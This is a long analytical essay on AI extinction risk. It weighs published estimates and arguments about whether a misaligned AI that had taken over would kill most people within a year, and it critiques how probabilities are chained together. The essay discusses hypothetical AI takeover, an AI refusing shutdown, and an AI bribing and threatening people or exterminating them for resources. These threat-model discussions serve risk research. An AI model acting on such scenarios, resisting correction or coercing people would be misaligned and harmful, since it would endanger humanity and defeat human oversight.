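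The argument is a strong reply to RAND's view that extinction would be very hard to cause. The communities that save humanity in RAND's pandemic scenario are free to close their borders and defend themselves, which they might not be under an established AI government. The historical comparison is weaker on how an AI would win control, because Germany had an army in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, whereas an AI without robots would need people to do this.

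The Observatory's reply makes eventual extinction more plausible than RAND suggests, while removing one of the main reasons for an AI to kill most people in the first year. A quick surrender would leave the AI most of the year for killing, and mass killing would be much easier if it already controlled food, power and governments than if it were still fighting for them. But once people could no longer threaten it, the AI would have no need to hurry. It could kill them over decades, let their numbers fall or leave them alone.

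## Whether an AI that had taken over would kill people

An AI with nothing more to fear from people might still kill them, either because it wanted them dead or because their survival got in the way of something else it wanted. Both explanations assume that an AI can want things. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the British mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, in which Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now calls his arguments from that period "layer-1", meaning objections that occur to people when they first think about an issue and that already have well-known replies. He is still too uncertain about the risk to argue for any particular view of it.

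### What it means for an AI to want something

The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI has feelings. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Another supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, finds a simple form of this behaviour in thermostats and amoebas but not in rocks. If someone opens a window, a thermostat turns up the heating until the room is warm again. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is lower ground beyond it.

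Critics think this definition avoids the real issue. The book says that whether the chess program Stockfish truly wants to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that predictions about AI depend on whether it really has wants and intentions. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

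Stockfish is a good example for both sides. Anyone who predicts that it will find strong moves will be right, whatever happens inside it. But it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it steers only chess games. The definition shows that a machine can have aims without having feelings. The argument for extinction also requires that a capable AI pursue the same aims in every situation, which doesn't follow from the definition.

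Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power and protection from being switched off. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept is too murky to predict much, and that armchair predictions of this kind have rarely come true. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover is likely, but it matters much less for what would happen afterwards, because an AI that had seized the world would already have pursued something with great persistence against human opposition.

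### The argument that nobody would survive

Soares and Yudkowsky think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably be goal-oriented, and that its goals will very probably be the wrong ones.

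The last of these steps comes from how developers make AI. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that companies grow these systems rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, an AI rewarded for answers that please its users might come to value text that resembles thanks. It would help people while they were its only source of such text, but would no longer need them once it could produce the text itself.

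*Resources for Chapter 5* argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI with alien aims would therefore have little reason to keep people as workers, trading partners or company. It would have some reason to remove them, because people use land and energy and might build a rival AI. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth.

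The argument is strong on why such an AI wouldn't need people. But a gardener who doesn't need birds may still leave them alone if getting rid of them isn't worth the trouble, or if the gardener likes them a little. Whether a superintelligence would kill people therefore depends on how much it would gain by doing so and on whether it cared about them even slightly.

### What it would cost to spare people

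In Redwood Research notes that he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt tries to estimate how likely misaligned AIs would be to kill people if they took over. He considers three causes of death: the takeover itself, the industrial expansion that follows, and an active wish by the AIs to kill people or do something just as bad to them.

He gives industrial expansion the most weight. If AIs with effectively all power didn't care about people at all, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of growth. For example, the AIs might boil the oceans, or break down the living world for energy and materials.

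But sparing people would take a tiny share of the AIs' resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, most of which are in space. A billionth of a million dollars is a tenth of a cent. People spared this way might only survive in shelters on a ruined planet. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

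An AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore use some of its resources to keep them alive. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or other beings might reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt mentions possible rewards from aliens that the AI might meet later and from acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

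He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that slight concern would not be enough at about 20%. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. Slight concern might not be enough if the AI were so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it, or if several AIs were racing to expand and none could afford to slow down. An AI might also simply never get around to such a minor priority, as people often don't.

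Greenblatt also raises his estimate of the chance of survival for two possibilities: an AI might care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them (he gives this perhaps a 30% chance), or it might not want to expand quickly at all. With both included, he puts the chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

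The 85% does most of the work. A reader who commented on the notes could not honestly put the chance of even a little concern above 10% to 15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the calculation gives

0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 0.10,

so people would have about a 90% chance of *not* surviving in this way, before the further adjustments. The two of them agree about how cheap it would be to spare people and still reach nearly opposite conclusions.

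Soares and Yudkowsky agree with the commenter. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they answer "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way, and that most slightly human-like preferences wouldn't lead to a slightly nice future. The AI's fondness for thanks in the invented case above is about as human-like as a preference can be, but it gives the AI no reason to keep anybody alive.

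An AI that cared slightly about humanity might still not be willing to give up a small share of its resources for us. A billionth of everything within its reach could be as much as a galaxy. If the AI set aside a tiny share for each of its concerns, it would use that galaxy for humanity. But if it compared its options one at a time, it might slightly prefer a galaxy full of computers, however many galaxies it already had.

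The way people treat animals is mixed evidence about how a powerful AI would treat people. People make real sacrifices to protect some animals with nothing to gain, which shows that a powerful species can care about weaker ones, but they also kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. Gowers says that the nicer people are to animals, the easier it is to hope, perhaps unrealistically, that a superhuman AI would be nice to people. It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which might pass on some human kindness, but it has no evolutionary history of living in groups.

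### Adding up Greenblatt's figures

The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because a weak AI would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill people. But an AI might avoid killing people to keep its human allies for a while. If the expansion doesn't cause extinction, he estimates that the takeover kills about 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. This estimate includes killings after an incomplete victory, when humans still pose a slight threat to the AI and it wants to secure its position.

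He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people. People are prominent in the training data, so an AI might end up with strong preferences about them, including harmful ones, but he expects most AIs would settle on less specific preferences after reflection.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
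| Active wish to kill or harm | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |
| Total | 24%, which he rounds to 25% | |

Adding the three chances is slightly too simple, since the 5% applies only if the expansion hasn't already killed everyone, but the correction is under one point. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt judges that about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is then

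25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

or roughly half.

None of these estimates is for a one-year period. Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so most of his 25% could come from deaths generations later. He also counts as death some outcomes in which the body might live on, such as an AI rewiring people's brains to make them approve of it.

The figures are consistent with anything from a 25% to a roughly 78% chance that at least half of humanity dies within 300 years. The chance is 25% if exactly 35% of people die in every case short of extinction, because more than half then die only in the 25% of cases that end in extinction. It is about 78% (25% + 0.75 × 70%) if half of humanity dies in 70% of the remaining cases and nobody dies in the rest, which also averages 35%. An estimate for the one-year scenario has to start in or below that range and then exclude every case in which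 the killing is slow.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone.

His main reason is that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back rather than wait quietly and hope for a place in a shelter. They would either stop the AI before it became too strong or become enough of a threat that it exterminated them. It would be odd for an AI to care so little about people that it let billions die through carelessness, yet enough to tolerate the angry survivors.

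He also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals prevent many deaths in a pandemic until they are full. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres can follow quickly. Power grids and factories protect people in the same way, and an AI that overwhelmed all these defences would face very little further resistance.

Levin compares the death toll of an AI takeover to that of plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. This comparison is weaker than his other arguments because passengers on one plane share a single impact, while people on different continents can have very different fates. Some catastrophes do kill a large share of a population but leave many survivors, as the Black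 Death did when it killed between a third and a half of Europe. But an AI hunting people everywhere at once would make their fates more alike than the plague did.

Finally, he thinks a rogue AI may not be rational enough to work out that sparing people would take few resources. He says that when current systems defy their users, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence with the same weakness could decide to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

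He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He also says that expected deaths, conditional on takeover, come to about 89%. Those numbers can't all assume a takeover, since even the highest toll in each group would give an average of only about 38%. The split appears to include futures in which no takeover happens. If the takeovers are the 29% and the 8%, and the middle group loses half of humanity on average, then

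(29% + 8% × 0.5) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%,

which matches his figure.

This reconstruction implies that nearly everyone dies in 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78%. It also assumes that none of the cases with very few deaths involves a takeover. If an AI could take over and leave almost everyone alive, as Greenblatt thinks quite possible, some of the 63% would be takeovers too, and expected deaths after a takeover would fall below 89%. If ten points of the 63% were takeovers, for example, the figure would be about 70%.

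Levin's reasoning about speed may matter more to the one-year scenario than his percentages. If the AI exterminated people because they resisted, it would probably do so quickly, to end the resistance.

### Why the two sides might fight

Resistance and extermination both take a lot of resources, so an AI and humanity might do better to make a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein studies this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in international relations.

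Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same resources. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of whatever they were fighting over. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share of the resources lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each expects to get 40% by fighting. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. The range is always as wide as d, the share a war would destroy, because a deal leaves that share for the two sides to divide.

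This bargain can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and humans think the AI's chance is 40%. The AI will hold out for at least 64% of the resources and humans for at least 48%, which adds up to 112%. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI, because nobody has fought a war like this before and test scores don't translate into chances of victory. Each side might also bluff. And many people assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool, so they would be certain of winning and see no reason to negotiate.

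A deal can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose there are two periods with equal resources to divide, and the winner of an early war keeps everything in both. The AI's chance of winning is 10% now but will be 90% later, and a war destroys 20% of the resources in each period. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI will later demand at least 0.72, leaving them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first period, they would get at most 1.28 in total, so they do better by attacking now. The AI could promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. It might also foresee the attack and strike first.

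Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. The same problem makes some compromises between humans and AI almost impossible, such as an AI accepting an off switch or humans letting an AI improve itself, because each would require one side to give up power.

Once a war starts, it could be hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that is more than 50% confident that the other will show it too. Human enemies often reach that confidence through shared limits, such as not bombing cities or not using gas, because both sides are vulnerable to these attacks. Such limits could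 be harder to reach with AI systems, which might have no civilians to protect, no reason to fear germs, and data centres in the middle of human cities.

Goldstein suggests creating such limits artificially, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Trade could also help by giving both sides more to lose.

Goldstein limits the model to AI of roughly human-level power. It does not apply to a vastly stronger AI, which would have no need to bargain with people. The model is therefore more useful for estimating deaths during a takeover than for predicting what an AI would do once it had won. War is most likely to kill large numbers of people if the two sides are close enough in strength for both to think it worth fighting.

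### Deliberate killing and side effects

Critch and Tsimerman classify AI catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The killing may be unintentional, or it may be intended by a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. An attack meant to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone still counts as intentional.

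The stories unfold at very different speeds. In the fastest, the company story, a robotics firm at war with governments releases lethal germs to protect itself, and most humans die within months. That would be quick enough for the one-year scenario, but it isn't an AI takeover, because people give the orders and no AI ends up in control. The same objection applies to the story about states, in which automated drone fleets keep retaliating against each other until almost everyone is dead.

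In the unintentional scenario, robots slowly gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the majority of consumers and voters. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, so machines stop growing food. Most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects within a few years, without anyone having seized power.

In the story where an AI intends to kill, a social media system obtains a more general AI by bribing and frightening an employee at another company. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A global war between the humans who accept them and those who don't kills a large portion of humanity. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI rule until robots can run the economy without them, when the AIs harvest people for building material and fuel. Even in this story, extinction comes well after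 the AIs have won. The story fits the one-year scenario only if the war killed more than half of humanity in its first year.

The harvesting also shows that the difference between killing people intentionally and killing them as a side effect can be small. An AI that takes people apart for materials hates them no more than one that covers the land with solar panels and lets them starve. Both kill for resources, and neither needs to act by a particular date.

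### Which motives imply speed

An AI would have the clearest reason to kill people quickly if it feared resistance, because every month that armed opponents stayed alive would give them time to sabotage power lines, launch missiles or build a rival AI. But it might not need to kill people to be safe from them. Confiscating weapons and advanced computers could be enough, as long as the AI could keep people from getting more.

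An AI that needed resources would usually not have to kill people within a year to get them. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, in line with Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, waste heat would reach about 1% of the absorbed sunlight after six years. That is similar to the heating effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere so far. After nearly thirteen years, waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight and make the planet unlivable for almost everyone. An AI could start from a larger industrial base or grow faster, but yearly doubling from today's level would not boil the oceans within a year.

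Neglect could be faster. If an AI controlled the fuel, fertiliser and electricity that food production depends on and diverted them to other uses, famine could begin within months. People would try to grow their own food, and whether the AI let them would partly determine how many survived the year. Impatience or a race between several AIs could also speed up the killing, although Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would be less interested in a long campaign for power and more willing to accept a deal.

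An AI that actively wanted to exterminate humanity might act at once, or it might wait until robots could replace the last human workers.

An AI that is only slightly more powerful than its human opponents therefore has the strongest motive to act quickly. But it is also the most likely to depend on human technicians, and the least likely to be able to kill billions of people without destroying the power stations and factories it needs.

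## Combining the steps into one probability

A forecaster can combine the conditions examined so far into one probability by multiplying their individual probabilities, as long as the forecaster estimates each one assuming that the earlier conditions have come true. Several published estimates of AI risk were made this way, although they cover broader events.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a short one:

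p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄.

It starts from transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. The four terms are:

- p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period;
- p₂, the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere;
- p₃, the probability that an AI that has taken over is misaligned;
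- p₄, the probability that an AI whose goals were good at first is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct those goals if they turn out to be harmful.

The sum has two parts because the AI could cause doom either by having the wrong goals from the start or by beginning well and going wrong later. In the second case, for example, its factories might emit a pollutant that nobody knew was dangerous, and the AI might refuse to change course. If all four probabilities are 50%, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, or about 19% in total.

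Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has estimated the four terms separately. They made up inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's overall estimates, which range from 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one set, AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of not being corrigible. This set gives an overall probability of 20%, almost the same as setting all four terms to 50%.

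Their formula doesn't estimate the probability of the one-year scenario, because their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment and sets no time limit. Their definition of takeover also includes people handing decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper. That would count toward the one-year scenario only if the AI later attacked the people who had put it in charge.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in 2021 while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a longer chain. The chain concerns AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that makes plans and understands what power would allow it to do. Each step assumes the ones above it.

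| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
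| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the separate steps.

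Carlsmith asks about misalignment before takeover, while Growiec and Prettner ask about it afterwards. The order doesn't change the product as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. More importantly, Carlsmith's chain covers only one route to catastrophe, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of his steps.

### A chain for the one-year scenario

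The one-year scenario needs four factors:

- **Capable AI:** AI that could take over the world arrives within the period, for example by 2100.
- **Takeover:** given such AI, misaligned AI takes over within the same period.
- **Mass death:** given a takeover, more than half of humanity dies because of it, at any speed.
- **Speed:** given those deaths, more than half of humanity dies within a year of the AI's first open act.

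The robot version adds the probability that robots do most of the killing. The inputs below are illustrations, not findings.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Takeover | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mass death | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **One-year scenario** | **0.09%** | **3.2%** | **42%** |
| Robots do most of the killing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
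| **Robot version** | **0.03%** | **1%** | **13%** |

Carlsmith's figures give a rough check on the middle takeover input of 20%. His second to fifth steps multiply to about 8%, which is his original probability that humanity loses power if capable AI is possible. To get an overall figure above 10% without changing his first and last steps, he would need at least 16%. The 20% input is slightly higher, but it also covers another 30 years. For mass death, 40% is within the 25% to 78% range that Greenblatt's estimates allow. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the speed factor, so 50% is mostly a guess.

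The high result is more than 460 times the low one. To see where the difference comes from, keep three factors at their middle values and change only the fourth:

| Factor changed | With its low value | With its high value | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| Takeover | 0.3% | 11.2% | 35 |
| Mass death | 2.4% | 7.2% | 3 |
| Speed | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.3 |

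Doubling any factor doubles the result, but the takeover factor affects it most because people disagree about that factor most, and because a small probability has more room to grow than one already near 1.

The range for speed may be too narrow. Someone who expects AI to depend on human workers for decades, and to have no reason to hurry once it has won, might put that factor at 0.05, while someone who expects a superintelligence to strike everywhere at once might put it at 0.95. With the other factors at their middle values, the combined probability would range from 0.3% to 6%.

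The robot factor of 0.3 is on the high side, given how many robots the killing would require. A factor of 0.05 would lower the probabilities for the robot version to about 0.005%, 0.2% and 2%.

A person who can't choose between the three columns shouldn't simply report the middle one. Suppose someone gives the low and high columns a 25% chance each of being right, and the middle column 50%. The overall probability is

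0.25 × 0.09% + 0.5 × 3.2% + 0.25 × 42% ≈ 12%.

Nearly all of this comes from the high column. So a forecaster who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong can still end up with a fairly high probability, unless that forecaster gives them only a very small chance of being right.

### How a chain can mislead

The multiplication rule does not require the steps to be independent. It requires probabilities that already take the earlier steps into account, and people often supply ordinary averages instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI turns out to be hard to control in half of all futures with capable AI and easy to control in the other half:

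| Futures with capable AI | Chance of takeover | Chance that most people would die after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 38% | 70% |
| Easy to control | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 40% |

Multiplying the averages gives an 8% chance of a takeover followed by mass death. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.38 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 13.4%,

because 95% of the takeovers happen in futures where AI is hard to control. The right mass-death factor is therefore 67%, and the middle estimate for the one-year scenario rises from 3.2% to 5.4%.

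A link between steps can also lower the combined probability. An AI strong enough to win easily may have less reason to kill its opponents. If the 70% and 10% in the table were swapped, so that takeovers were common where mass death was unlikely, the correct mass-death factor would be 13% and the middle estimate would be about 1%.

Splitting an event into more steps can make it look less likely than it is. Most people are reluctant to give anything uncertain a probability of 98%, so they write 80% or 70%. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to 2.8%, and twenty multiply to 0.08%. In 2015, Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump had to clear six hurdles to win the Republican nomination, with about a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to roughly 2%. Trump cleared them all, and each early success should have made the later ones look much more likely.

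Multiplying many steps together can also make extinction look likely, if each step is one that humanity must survive. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% feels reasonable for any one of them. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction within the hundred years, although the forecaster knows nothing in particular about a year like 2093.

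One test is to rewrite the argument with fewer steps and see whether the final probability changes. Carlsmith reduced his six steps to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this was a weak test, since he was already used to his longer version. A shorter argument can also mislead, because a step that looks simple can contain several conditions that must all hold.

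A chain also gives too low a total if the event can happen without one of its steps. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate has this problem. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, without any strong incentive to use it. The four factors for the one-year scenario are less prone to this error because the scenario's definition requires all of them. But a forecaster could still underestimate the takeover factor by imagining only one route, such as a superintelligence escaping from a laboratory, and forgetting that an AI might start with control of an army.

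Leaving out ways to survive has the opposite effect and makes the estimated probability of destruction too high. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might avoid destruction. A forecaster can estimate the chance that each one fails, given that the previous ones have failed, and multiply these chances to get the probability of destruction. The list might omit, for instance, the possibility that several powerful AIs keep each other in check even though none of them is safe alone.

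Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on that work, warns about the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. A tree is one alternative to a single line of steps. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a project at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, divides the future into scenarios that can't happen together. Each scenario has a probability, and so does doom within it. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives the total:

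P(doom) = P(scenario 1) × P(doom, given scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(doom, given scenario 2) + …

A tree makes it easier to include several routes and to keep linked conditions together, as in the example of AI that is easy or hard to control. Whoever builds the tree still has to think of all the important scenarios, or add one that covers everything else.

A vivid story, such as one about drones hunting people through a city, can also make an estimate too high. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He thinks such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody considered. He also notes that he discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues who are already worried about it. Writing down an estimate before asking friends for theirs helps a little, since people who copy each other's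 numbers can reach agreement without any new evidence.

### The 2.6% estimate

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of steps to argue against the near-certainty of extinction claimed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger lists five ways humanity might escape, each assuming that the previous ones have failed. Harms checked with the blogger what the steps meant before criticising them.

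| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all such AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch AI behaving dangerously, shut it down and ban it worldwide | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

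The arithmetic is correct:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The 2.6% is the estimated chance that misaligned AI eventually kills everyone or radically disempowers humanity. It has no deadline, since the first step extends into the very distant future. If we treat that outcome as a takeover, applying the middle inputs for mass death and speed gives about 0.5% for the one-year scenario. Bentham's Bulldog calls a 2.6% risk insane and says in the review that the world should do far more to prevent it.

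Harms thinks the estimate commits the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's term for updating too little after each step, failing to consider other routes, and habitually choosing middling probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog replies that each step explicitly assumes the earlier ones failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open whether the individual numbers reflect the earlier failures.

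Harms's strongest argument is about the second and third steps. By the third step, ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe. Yet the reasons for optimism include steering AI with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are much the same methods. Counting them twice makes the estimate for the third step too optimistic.

He suggests merging the two steps. Together, their two 70% chances give a 91% chance that somebody solves the problem, because

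0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

Merging them doesn't change the total, but it means estimating one probability instead of two. Someone who would readily accept two separate estimates of 70% might hesitate to put the combined chance at 91%. If they put it at 80%, the final estimate would be 5.8%, and at 70% it would be 8.6%.

Harms also objects to the 60% chance of a successful shutdown. For a shutdown to succeed, he says, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But Harms himself warns against multiplying probabilities this way, and the steps are clearly linked, since a world that had united and won a fight against AI would be much more likely to ban it. Even if the chance of a successful shutdown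 is only one-third, the final estimate rises only to about 4.3%.

His argument about bans is stronger. The book's title is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so a worldwide ban would not prove it wrong. In the blogger's own figures, without the first and fourth ways out, the chance of disaster is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%.

That figure is still far from the book's position, but nearly three times the headline number. Harms would use only two steps, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. He doesn't derive the 5% from anything, so it is no better supported than the estimate he criticises.

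On the last step, Harms doubts that AI would need exotic technology to win. If it couldn't make engineered organisms or microscopic machines, it "could just use robots with guns". That would make robots a more likely method in scenarios where AI kills people, but only if the AI had enough robots.

### Estimates from past cases

Someone who distrusts chains of probabilities can start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. Doctors do this when they start with how often a treatment has worked for similar patients, then adjust for the individual patient. Nothing closely resembles the arrival of superhuman AI, so Zach Freitas-Groff tried several loose comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and his estimates concern the superhuman kind.

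He asked how often the past cases ended in extinction or a comparable disaster, and what share of resources the newcomer gained control of. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Extinction or comparable disaster | Control of resources, or a substitute for it |
|---|---|---|
| A far more capable species appears, as humans did | 6.7% of other species die out | 6% |
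| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | No estimate |

Different ways of combining the classes give probabilities of human extinction by 2070 from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For AI control of the resources people have now, the probabilities range from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%.

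The result depends heavily on the type of average used. For newly capable species, an ordinary average of the figures gives 6.7%, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, gives 0.5%. A few high values pull up the ordinary average, while very low values have more influence on the geometric mean. Some of the summary figures also look wrong. For example, the 30.5% for AI systems is lower than its smallest input, 34.3%, which is impossible for an average whose weights add up to one. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and doesn't want it treated as conclusive.

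The figure for inventions shows how much an estimate can depend on its starting assumption. Humanity has survived every threatening invention so far, so the observed frequency of extinction is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero too, Freitas-Groff starts with what statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

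0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

The estimate is 5% with 9 threatening inventions on the list and 0.5% with 99, so someone has to decide whether, for example, dynamite and gunpowder belong on it. A perfect record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have recorded a case of human extinction.

The estimate for AI control is higher than the one for extinction partly because powerful groups often take resources without wiping out the people who had them. Governments and companies, for example, control a large share of the world's wealth without having killed most of their citizens or customers. The gap also depends on which classes contribute to each estimate. Governments count only toward control, while asteroids and faulty cars count only toward disaster. For newly capable species, the class closest to the usual argument about AI, the averages for extinction and control are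 almost the same.

Control in this sense is also much weaker than an AI takeover, because it measures a share of resources and doesn't require the AI to act against anyone's wishes. As with an expected death toll, an expected share of 20% is not a 20% chance of takeover, since AI might run a fifth of the economy in every future without ever taking over. The figure therefore can't simply serve as the probability of takeover when the steps are multiplied together.

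Freitas-Groff expects critics to object that people will play "reference-class tennis", each side picking the comparison that suits it. He answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight someone gives to what humans have done to other species, the more worried about AI they should be.

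None of the classes provides a good estimate of speed. Humans helped drive many large animals to extinction by hunting them with spears, setting fires and taking over land, but this took centuries or millennia. A forecaster who used those extinctions to estimate the chance of mass death would need a separate reason to think that AI would exterminate humanity within a year.

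## Gradual transitions and how their probabilities compare

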